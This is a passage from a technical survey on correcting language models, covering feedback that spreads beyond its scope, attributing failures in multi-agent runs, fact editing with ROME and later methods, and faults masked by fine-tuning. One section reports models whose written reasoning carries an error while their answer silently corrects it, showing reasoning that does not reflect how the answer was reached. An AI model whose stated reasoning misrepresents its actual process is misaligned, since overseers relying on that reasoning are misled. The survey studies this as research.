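| Comment in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Comment in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
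| Training on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| Training on revised answers and unchanged examples | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| Preference pairs alone | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

C3PO had somewhat lower adherence than putting the comment in the prompt, but it reduced the spread to cases where the comment did not apply by more than two-thirds. Training on preference pairs alone had a larger effect where the comment did not apply than where it did. That comparison is a little unfair, because any change raises the spread score, while changes for the worse lower the adherence score.

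When Stephan and colleagues protected the other prompts more strictly, by making the model match its original probabilities for every possible next token on them, the model also followed the comment less well on prompts where it did apply. This could happen if the model uses the same weights for both kinds of prompt, but the researchers did not look inside it.

C3PO uses GPT-4 to predict a comment's scope from a single sentence, and GPT-4 also scored most of the results. If the predicted scope is too broad, training will spread the comment just as broadly. Xue and colleagues later limited needless refusals with the same basic remedy, training on close cases that should not change. Work on comments has since moved towards learning more from each one. Song and colleagues tested whether comments improve first attempts, but not whether they affect unrelated requests. Tayal and colleagues list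 four main challenges for the field: the quality of comments, the design of tools that supply them, malicious comments and the lack of formal guarantees. Their list does not include the spread of comments beyond their scope.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

A useful comment has to identify the cause of an error, but often people know only that the outcome was wrong. *Failure attribution* is the task of using the record of a failed run to work out which step caused the failure. Researchers mostly study it in systems of *agents*, language models that carry out tasks over many steps by using tools and passing work to one another.

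*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one example, a system had to count the films that appear in two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved the right table at step 12. The decisive error came at step 16, when another agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in that table. At step 19, the system answered five instead of six.

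*Step-level accuracy* is the share of failed runs in which a method names the right step. *Agent-level accuracy* requires naming only the right agent, which is easier because one agent may take many steps. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for this task. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the original methods reached step-level accuracies of only 25.5% and 8.8% on the benchmark's two parts.

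Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked several leading models to find the faulty step. GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest on short records (averaging 9 steps), with 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on long ones (averaging 29 steps), with 39.3%. The scores on long records are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests a test of only 28 runs, so small differences between models mean little.

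Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, has the best results on Who&When among the methods discussed here. A language model first maps which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and chooses the step whose correction would most plausibly have made the run succeed. With the model GLM-5.2, DeFA found the right step in 52.7% of runs and the right agent in 72.3%. The same model scored 17.9% and 62.5% when it answered after reading the whole record at once.

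These diagnoses can be useful even though they are often wrong. Deng and colleagues fed them into a system that turns lessons from past runs into written skills for later tasks, and accuracy on those tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points. But the agent reads these skills as instructions, so the result doesn't show what effect training it on the diagnoses would have.

Missing information explains some of the failures. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs that includes the inputs. With complete records, the paper's main method averaged 65.9% accuracy in identifying the agent at fault and 30.3% in identifying the step. Without the inputs and system descriptions, accuracy fell to about 54% and 17%. Letting the method rerun the system from a suspected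 step raised step-level accuracy to 33.3%. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model together with its prompts and tools. It beat the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 14.2 points in agent-level accuracy on TraceElephant.

A model's activations may also reveal the faulty step more accurately than its answer does. Zheng and colleagues trained probes on the activations of seven small models as they read the records. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best prompt found the faulty step in 14.3% of short runs, while a probe found it in 47.6%. Only the probe learned from labelled examples, which may explain part of the difference.

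### Whether the scores measure diagnosis

A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, seems much easier. DeFA finds the right step in 80.3% of 300 runs sampled from it. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's developers built the full set of 12,326 failed runs by inserting an error into successful runs and keeping each result only if the outcome changed to failure. This gives good evidence that the labelled step caused the failure, but the insertion can leave traces.

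In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately, so it could not compare a claim with earlier steps. In 311 runs from a text-game agent, it found the faulty step every time, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8%. In 3,276 runs from another system, the classifier found the faulty step in 95.2%. The faulty steps may state their mistakes plainly enough to recognize in isolation, or they may carry signs that the mistakes were inserted. The audit can't separate these explanations.

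The text-game runs also had a more obvious flaw. In 310 of 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error, so one could find the error by looking for the last step with any reasoning. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on the correct labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. They then added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error where it was. The fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, without this training, lost at most 9. Although the labels were all correct, the fine-tuned models had learned to depend on where the reasoning stopped.

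The results also differ between inserted and natural errors. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 both found 50.3% of the faulty turns. On natural failures alone, GPT-4.1 found 54.5% and the classifier only 20.0%. The audit did not test DeFA, so nobody knows how much of its 80.3% depends on such clues. Its 52.7% on the original Who&When is probably a better guide to how well it diagnoses ordinary failures.

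The labels for natural failures have a different problem: experts often disagree about the cause. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. For example, one expert might blame an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another considers that a reasonable plan.

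In and colleagues therefore had models rank the possible causes and compared the rankings with how many experts had marked each step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long runs and 0.79 on short ones, where 1 is a perfect match, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. They probably go too far in concluding that models seemed poor at this task mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. Their experts received no guidance on what to count as a cause and could mark any number of steps, which would increase disagreement. Chen and colleagues' annotators, who had to choose a single step, agreed considerably more often than chance before discussing their answers, and models still found that step less than a third of the time.

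Which agent gets blamed also depends on how blame is defined. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Deng and colleagues blame the invention, because correcting it would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues blame the failed check, because the run was still recoverable until then. Developers who train on these diagnoses will therefore correct different agents, depending on which definition they use.

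### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even a perfect reading of a model's written reasoning may not reveal how the model reached its answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning that models write before they answer, and the models continued from there. In one example, the model carried the error through its reasoning to a conclusion of $20, but then gave the right answer, $18.

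On a set of school arithmetic problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 to 32 billion parameters gave the right answer without correcting the error in their written reasoning in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected it in writing in fewer than 6%. On harder problems, they gave the right answer but left the error uncorrected in 41% to 59% of cases. The smaller Qwen3-4B made written corrections more often. On the arithmetic problems, it corrected the error in writing in 42.7% of cases and gave the right answer without a written correction in 20.1%.

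Phan and colleagues used unpublished problems to test whether the models were just remembering the answers, and hid the question to test whether they were solving the problems again. Silent correction persisted in both tests. The researchers also calculated the average difference in activations between runs with silent correction and runs with sound reasoning. Adding this difference to the activations made the models better at detecting errors, and subtracting it made them worse. This suggests that the models have an internal way of detecting errors that doesn't appear in their reasoning.

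Silent correction is much rarer when the mistakes are the model's own. It occurred in at most 1.9% of ordinary runs, but most ordinary runs contain no mistake to correct. Among runs whose reasoning reached a wrong conclusion, the highest rate was about 11%, for the 8-billion-parameter model on the arithmetic problems. The written reasoning and the answer therefore usually agree in ordinary runs, but that doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the answer.

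A correction can describe the text accurately and still fail to address the mechanism that produced the answer. If a reviewer points out that 3 + 4 is not 6, training on the corrected line makes the model more likely to write 7 there. If the model had already reached the right final answer by other means, this training may change how it writes its reasoning but not the mechanism behind the answer.

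A correct diagnosis in words improves the training text, but it doesn't ensure that training changes the weights that caused the error. If a reviewer correctly tells the dose model that it used the wrong unit, and the model then trains on its revised answer of 300 mg, the training example no longer contains the reviewer's explanation. Training may still lower the drug's stored rate instead of fixing the unit error.

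## Corrected facts and the facts that depend on them

In *fact editing*, the editor specifies the exact change to make as a subject, a relation and a new object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in" and "Paris". The edited model should give the new object, update its answers to questions that depend on it, and leave everything else unchanged. Because the change is specified exactly, a vague correction can't explain a failed edit. The editor also chooses which weights to change, instead of leaving that to gradient descent over the whole network.

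Most experiments insert false facts. A model rarely gives these false answers before the edit, so researchers can be fairly sure that the edit caused them.

### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

To decide which weights to edit, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a form of activation patching called *causal tracing*. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

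1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and "Seattle" becomes less probable.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest.

The effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring the output of MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6.

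Meng and colleagues then restored early activations while holding the later MLP blocks in their noisy state. The early activations lost their effect, so they must have worked through those blocks. The researchers concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name. Attention in later layers then carries the relevant property to the end of the prompt.

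### Rewriting one fact

An MLP block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, $W$. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory. The vector it multiplies is a *key* $k$, which represents the subject, and the product is a *value* $v = Wk$, which represents what the model recalls about that subject. One matrix can store many such pairs approximately.

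ROME (rank-one model editing) first finds the key $k_*$ for the subject. It runs the model on about 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name and averages the keys at the last token. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that, if produced by the block, would make the model give the new answer. The search also penalizes changes in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.

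Finally, ROME changes $W$ so that $k_*$ retrieves $v_*$, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text, summarizes which keys commonly occur. The update is a column times a row, so it has rank 1, like the smallest LoRA adapter.

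The formula also gives the effect on any other subject. If that subject has key $k$, its value changes by

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*).$$

The edit spreads to other subjects by a fraction that depends on how similar their keys are to the edited subject's key. For the edited subject, the fraction is 1. If it is 0.2 for another tower, that tower's value moves by a fifth of the same change, even if the two towers are unrelated. The formula does not account for logical connections between facts.

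Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false facts. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL. The first two columns give the percentage of cases in which the model preferred the new answer to the old one. Neighbour cases here involve similar subjects for which the old answer is true, and the last column gives the percentage of these in which the model still preferred the old answer.

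| Method | Edited statement | Reworded statement | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the new statement changed the answers for many similar subjects. Limiting the size of the weight changes protected those subjects, but the model then often failed to give the new fact when the researchers reworded the prompt. ROME mostly avoided both problems, but it works in only one direction. An edit to "The Space Needle is in Seattle" does not change the model's answer to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit.

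### Storage and the best place to edit

ROME's success seemed to confirm that tracing had found where models store facts. Averaged over many facts, edits also generalized best at roughly the layers tracing had picked out. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this also held for individual facts.

In one experiment, researchers traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly, then used ROME to edit each fact separately at nine layers. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked well outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method normally make their edits. If a fact should be edited where the model stores it, edits should have worked best at layers with strong tracing effects.

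At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits did slightly worse where tracing effects were stronger. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

This result is partly a ceiling effect, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried tasks with more variation, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or forcing the right answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses. They used four editing methods, including two forms of fine-tuning with limited weight changes. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the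 variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues discuss two explanations. One is that tracing finds where activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, which need not be the best place to change the model's output. The other is that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. Because each block adds its output to the residual stream, a strong new contribution from one layer can outweigh what several others supply. The researchers find this surprising too, because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones.

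If the second explanation is right, an edit can succeed completely while the old fact remains elsewhere in the network. The edit would then have corrected the answer by changing the wrong mechanism, even though the editor chose the location deliberately.

### One new sibling and six tests

When one fact changes, others usually have to change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues call these further changes *ripple effects* in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). Later work also uses the term for changes to facts that should have stayed the same.

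Their benchmark, RippleEdits, tests both. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Test | Question | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Composition I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Composition II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
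| Aliases | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Preservation | Who else is a sibling of Prince? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

The two composition tests differ in where the edited fact comes in the chain. In the first, the model starts from Prince and must then recall a fact about the new sibling. In the second, it starts from the record label and must identify Prince before it can use the edit.

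The benchmark contains 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded, and only questions whose original answers the model had known, so ignorance does not explain the failures. They compared ROME with MEMIT, which extends it to many facts and spreads the change over several layers, and MEND, which trains a second network to turn gradients into local edits. The table shows accuracy on GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three sets of facts:

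| Test | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Composition I | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Composition II | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Relation specificity | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

Aliases were much easier, with at least 86.8% accuracy for every model and method. The low scores for relation specificity are the most worrying, because they mean that after a successful edit, the model usually gave wrong answers about other facts on the same subject that it had previously answered correctly.

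In many failures, the edit changed the model's answer to a dependent question without making it correct. In a sample of 200 of ROME's failures on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the model gave its old answer in only 20.5% of cases. It avoided answering in 45%, with words such as "unknown" or "a mystery", and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in the other 34.5%.

Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights, worked much better. On LLaMA, this beat ROME by an average of 29 points. GPT-3, which the researchers could test only this way, averaged between 77.7% and 90.3% on the three sets. These models could often reason from a fact given in the prompt, so their failures after ROME probably have more to do with how the edit stored the fact than with an inability to reason about it.

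### Which related facts move

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, propose that a related fact moves with the edited one if the two depend on similar weights. Let $P(a_x \mid q_x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a_x$ to question $q_x$ about the edited fact, and $P(a_y \mid q_y)$ the same for a related fact. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

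$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P(a_y \mid q_y)\big).$$

The reasoning is easiest to see for one small gradient step. A step of size $\eta$ that raises the first probability changes the weights by $\eta\,\nabla P(a_x \mid q_x)$. The second probability then changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\nabla P(a_x \mid q_x)\cdot\nabla P(a_y \mid q_y).$$

A gradient step that makes the first answer more probable also makes the second more probable if their gradients point in similar directions, but hardly changes the second's probability if the gradients are at right angles. ROME does not take gradient steps, but its update also affects other facts in proportion to how similar their keys are to the edited fact's key.

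On RippleEdits, the correlation between GradSim and how well a change spread reached 0.85. The points fell into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues think correspond to successful and unsuccessful edits, so some of this correlation may only reflect whether the edit worked. They also did not alter gradient similarity to see whether ripple effects changed.

The measure does help explain some strange errors. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, both GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 still completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for a statement and its negation are very similar, so an edit to one moves the other in the same direction. A model may also give "Syria" as the language DiCaprio speaks, because the gradient for that answer is closer to the edit's than the gradient for "Arabic" is. An edit in English often has little effect in Chinese,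 where the gradient similarity was near zero.

Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and damage to facts that should stay the same, on the tests of preservation and relation specificity. Other measures of closeness seem to predict this damage better. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* that edits tend to disturb facts whose internal representations resemble that of the edited fact, even when the facts have no logical connection to it. The best method they tested severely affected 16.5% of unrelated facts.

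### Editing methods in 2026

Newer methods almost always succeed at the edit itself. Related facts remain much harder, according to Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. They applied 839 edits about popular subjects in sequence, in batches of 10. The table shows some of the results for LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters, as percentages:

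| Method | Edited fact | Logical generalization | Composition | Aliases | Relation specificity | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3 | 53.8 | 37.3 | 58.2 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| MEMIT | 95.2 | 58.3 | 38.9 | 61.1 | 43.5 | 37.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 43.2 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 41.4 |
| GLAME | 98.7 | 63.1 | 48.6 | 65.3 | 56.3 | 48.4 |
| SAKE | 99.1 | 62.5 | 49.3 | 66.4 | 58.7 | 49.7 |
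| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 58.2 | 73.3 | 72.4 | 63.8 |

AlphaEdit allows only updates that leave the outputs for a large sample of other keys unchanged. GLAME uses a graph of known facts to find related ones. SAKE was the strongest existing method on three of the five tests of related facts. JNO is the paper's new method.

These scores are not comparable with those from 2023, because the researchers gave every method related facts along with each edit. Even with this help, most methods got about half or more of the composition questions wrong.

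It is also hard to spread an edit to the facts that depend on it without damaging others. Huang and colleagues tested five methods on GPT-J and found that 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. Damage was more common when those facts had keys close to the edited fact's key, as the formula for ROME would suggest, and when their keys were close to one another.

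JNO therefore chooses new values for the edited fact and its dependent facts together, before it changes any weights. It penalizes large changes to values whose keys are close to the keys of protected facts. A second penalty keeps the values of closely connected facts from moving too far apart. Removing the first penalty lowered relation specificity by 16.3 points and preservation by 19.2. Removing the second lowered the other three scores by about 11 points each.

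JNO also rejects an edit if the planned values would not produce the intended answers. It rejected 3.7% of requests in this test, which count as failures in the table. Without this check, it still beat SAKE on all five tests of related facts, though by a smaller margin. The method depends on lists of facts that should and should not change. In the researchers' audit, about 90% of these lists were free of errors and contradictions.

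### Editing the components that look facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that whether the location of a change matters depends on what one looks for when choosing it, although the result from Hase and colleagues might suggest that location hardly matters. Methods such as causal tracing measure a component's effect on the output, so they may favour components that turn a recalled fact into an answer over those that look up the fact.

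The researchers tested this with athletes and their sports, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To find the lookup components, they trained probes on each layer and selected the MLP blocks where the athlete's sport quickly became readable. They then fine-tuned either these blocks or the components selected by output tracing, keeping the number of trainable weights equal. The training data gave 16 or 64 athletes a wrong sport and included other facts and general text to keep the rest of the model the same.

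All the edits used the prompt "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of". The difference appeared when the researchers asked about the same athletes in multiple-choice form. Models with edited lookup components gave the new sport more often than the others, by more than 40 percentage points. Edits elsewhere hardly carried over to the new format.

Guo and colleagues also retrained each edited model on the original sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. One athlete's sport can't be inferred from another's, so any recovery above chance must come from information that the edit left in the weights. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the original answers after edits based on output tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup components. Probes of the early layers also recovered the original sport almost perfectly after edits based on output tracing, so those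 edits had masked the old fact instead of replacing it.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones because Hase and colleagues mainly tested whether an edit produced the new answer to prompts of the same kind, which edits at many different locations can do. The multiple-choice and retraining tests show what else the edit changed. But choosing components by their function did not always help. When the task was to reassign every athlete in one sport to golf, most choices of components performed about equally well.

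The approach also requires a good account of how the model recalls the fact. The researchers could not use the probes for CounterFact because its answers do not fall into a few categories, so they had to find the components that write the answer and then trace back to the MLP blocks that supply those components.

### Facts that a model recalls but does not use

Model editing methods change a chosen location in the network, but in ordinary fine-tuning, gradient descent determines where the changes occur. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied where fine-tuning puts new facts. They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions and answers from medical and academic databases. One training example stated that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo, and another that the drug Mecasermin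 targets IGFBP3. They then asked the models which drug targets the proteins expressed in the embryo.

After training on 1,000 medical facts, the models recalled about 99% of them directly but correctly answered only 7.8% to 18.2% of the two-step questions. They correctly answered 77% to 87% of the questions about what two subjects have in common, perhaps because the answer was usually one they had learned to give directly.

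#### Moving a fact to another layer

To find out whether the missing information was present in the network, Dai and colleagues used a method they call *self-patching*. They gave the model a two-step question it had failed and saved one layer's activations at the first subject ("embryo" in the example). They then reran the question, inserted those activations at the same words in a different layer, and checked whether the model gave the right answer. They repeated this for every pair of layers. Unlike causal tracing, self-patching doesn't require a successful run, and it only moves information the model has already computed.

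The table shows the percentage of two-step medical questions that three Qwen models answered correctly. The third column gives results for prompts that asked the models to write out the two steps. The fourth gives results with activations from an unrelated question.

| Parameters | No help | Written steps | Unrelated activations | Self-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 7.8 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 44.0 |
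| 3 billion | 11.4 | 28.8 | 18.4 | 54.2 |
| 7 billion | 12.4 | 39.0 | 19.4 | 50.4 |

The self-patching figures are an upper limit, because a question counts as recovered if any pair of layers works. The 3-billion-parameter model has 36 layers, which gives 1,296 pairs to try. The researchers tried fewer combinations with the unrelated activations, inserting each one only into the layer it came from. This makes the comparison too favourable to self-patching, though it is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

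Most of the successful pairs moved activations from early or late layers into the middle of the network. Activations from the one-step training question worked in much the same layers as those from the two-step question. Dai and colleagues conclude that training had often stored the fact where direct recall could use it but the middle layers, which combine facts, did not receive it in a usable form.

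The researchers think this happens because the error and the gradients are close to zero once the model answers the training questions correctly, so training barely changes the weights after that. In some runs, the fact later became usable in the middle layers and the model began to answer two-step questions. In others, the process stopped before that point. Full fine-tuning, which lets more weights change than LoRA does, helped only some models. When the researchers trained on the facts for one question at a time, the two Qwen models scored about 32% on two-step questions with LoRA and 60% with full fine-tuning, but the two LLaMA models stayed near 30%.

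#### Training the middle layers to match

The proposed remedy adds a second term to the training error. It pulls the subject's activations halfway through the network, $h^{\text{mid}}$, towards those three-quarters of the way through, $h^{\text{late}}$:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert h^{\text{mid}} - h^{\text{late}}\rVert^2}{\lVert h^{\text{late}}\rVert^2}.$$

The method averages the second term over the tokens of the subject's name and treats $h^{\text{late}}$ as fixed, so only the earlier layers have to adjust. This term stays active after the model has memorized the facts. Training requires no two-step questions.

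With $\lambda = 1$, accuracy on two-step questions rose in all four models but stayed below 20%. It rose from 8.5% to 16.6% in the smaller Qwen model and from 9.6% to 18.7% in the larger, but only from 8.9% to 10.6% and from 13.2% to 15.7% in the two LLaMA models. Direct recall stayed at about 98%. Applying the same term to the words just before the subject had no effect, which supports the idea that the position matters.

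### From edited facts to ordinary corrections

Of these experiments, the one by Dai and colleagues is closest to an ordinary correction because it used plain fine-tuning on questions and answers. However, it taught new facts rather than replacing wrong ones. A correction also has to compete with the old answer, which could make it harder for the new fact to reach the mechanisms that combine facts.

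Experiments that edit false facts into a model may exaggerate the damage from genuine corrections. Suppose a model wrongly outputs Frankfurt as the capital of Germany but correctly outputs Berlin as the seat of the German parliament. Correcting the capital to Berlin makes the two facts agree, so fewer related answers need to change than if the capital were edited to London, which would contradict much of what the model has learned. False edits can test whether changes spread to related facts, but they are a poor way to estimate how much a true correction needs to spread.

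Many ordinary errors aren't about a single fact. A model might, for example, habitually convert every patient's weight to pounds. ROME needs a subject whose name supplies the key, but this habit has no such subject, and no single new object could replace it. Meng and colleagues did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

An exact edit also depends on a correct diagnosis. An editor who blames the drug's rate for the wrong dose could use ROME to change the stored rate from 15 to 6.8 mg per kg. The edit might pass the usual tests, working when the question is reworded and leaving other drugs' rates unchanged, but the model would still convert the patient's weight to pounds.

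## Corrections that leave the fault in place

Suppose a corrected dose model answers 300 mg but still converts the patient's 20 kg to 44 pounds. Its fault is *masked*, meaning that the output has changed but the processing that produced the error still runs. One way to mask this fault is to lower the drug's stored rate. Another is to add a final step, so that the model still multiplies 44 by 15 to get 660 but then divides by 2.2.

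If $f(x)$ is the old processing's output and $g$ is the added step, the corrected model outputs $g(f(x))$. In this example, the added step corrects the dose of every drug with a rate per kilogram, so testing more of those drugs would not reveal the fault. The added step is also a replacement rule, because it makes the doses wrong for drugs with a rate per pound.

A model that had stopped converting weights would give the same answers to all these questions. To tell the two apart, researchers look for traces of the old processing. They can train a probe to read the old result from the activations, or remove a few components and see whether the old answers return. They can also retrain the model briefly on the old task and see whether it learns faster than a model that never had the skill. Guo and colleagues used a version of this last test to recover athletes' original sports from edited models.

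### Wrappers over an old skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, called an added step of this kind a *wrapper*. They worked mainly with small networks and artificial tasks, so they knew which skills each network had. In one experiment, a network learned to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In the most revealing version, 99.9% of the counting examples used the letter a and 0.1% used b.

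The researchers then fine-tuned the network to count b. In some of the fine-tuning sets, every string contained exactly one more b than a, so the network could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding one. Networks with so little training on b learned this shortcut. They did well on new strings with one more b than a and badly on other strings. They also soon stopped counting a correctly, as if they had lost that ability.

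But the networks still contained the skill of counting a's. In networks fine-tuned with small steps, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and made the network worse at its new task. Some improvement in counting was to be expected, because the researchers had searched for neurons whose removal would help with the old task. Still, removing so few neurons could hardly have worked unless the rest of the counting mechanism was intact. In most settings, the researchers could also use probes to read the number of a's from the activations.

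Retraining gave more mixed evidence. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on b, the researchers trained the networks to count a again. Networks with more early practice on b needed only 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had taken the shortcut needed about 3,000. A comparison network that had first learned to count b instead of a needed 4,500, and only succeeded with a larger learning rate. The shortcut networks therefore needed about a third fewer steps than the comparison network, which is a modest advantage if they had kept the ability to count a.

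The learning rate used for fine-tuning also mattered. The pruning result comes from a rate one-hundredth of the original. At one-tenth, probes recovered less of the old count from the networks that had taken the shortcut. Jain and colleagues also compiled a counting program directly into a network's weights. After fine-tuning at a low rate, this network still attended to the old letter. Higher rates changed what it attended to, but only when the shortcut was absent from the training data.

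In a more realistic test, the researchers took language models that write short children's stories and fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists. Two of the six resulting models wrote twists in only 12% of stories, the same share as a model that had never trained on twists. After 30 steps of retraining on twists, the two models reached 56% and 44%, while the comparison model reached 31%. After 300 steps, the two models were at 69% and 81%, and the comparison model was at 44%. Almost all the published percentages are multiples of 1/16, which suggests that each was calculated from about 16 stories, so the differences after 30 steps could be due to chance. But probes still detected twists inside the fine-tuned models, and during retraining those models' prediction error soon fell to a level that the comparison models never reached.

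According to *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the dominant view is that supervised fine-tuning mainly brings out abilities a model already has from pre-training. If that view is right, correcting a model this way will often change when it uses a faulty mechanism without changing the mechanism itself.

### A misleading cue that survives clean training

A developer who knows that a model relies on a misleading cue might fine-tune it on examples without the cue. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, showed that this can fail. They define a mechanism by what a network ignores. Suppose independent factors, such as an object's shape and its background, determine each image in a set $D$. Let $D_{i \to \alpha}$ be the same images with factor $i$ changed to $\alpha$. A network with weights $\theta$ is *invariant* to factor $i$ if random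 changes to that factor do not raise its average error:

$$L(\theta; D) = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\big[L(\theta; D_{i \to \alpha})\big].$$

Two networks are *mechanistically similar* if they are invariant to the same factors. A network that recognizes ships by their shape is invariant to the background, while one that relies on water is not. This definition concerns behaviour, so networks with quite different circuits can still count as similar. It is useful here because researchers can test for similarity without finding the circuits.

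The researchers trained networks on a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. In one experiment, 60% of the photographs contained a small box whose position revealed the category. They then fine-tuned the network on 2,500 photographs without boxes and tested it in four ways. In the last test, they replaced the photograph but kept the box, so a high score means the network relied on the box. All figures are percentages.

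| Method | No box | Box in its usual place | Box in a random place | Photograph replaced, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
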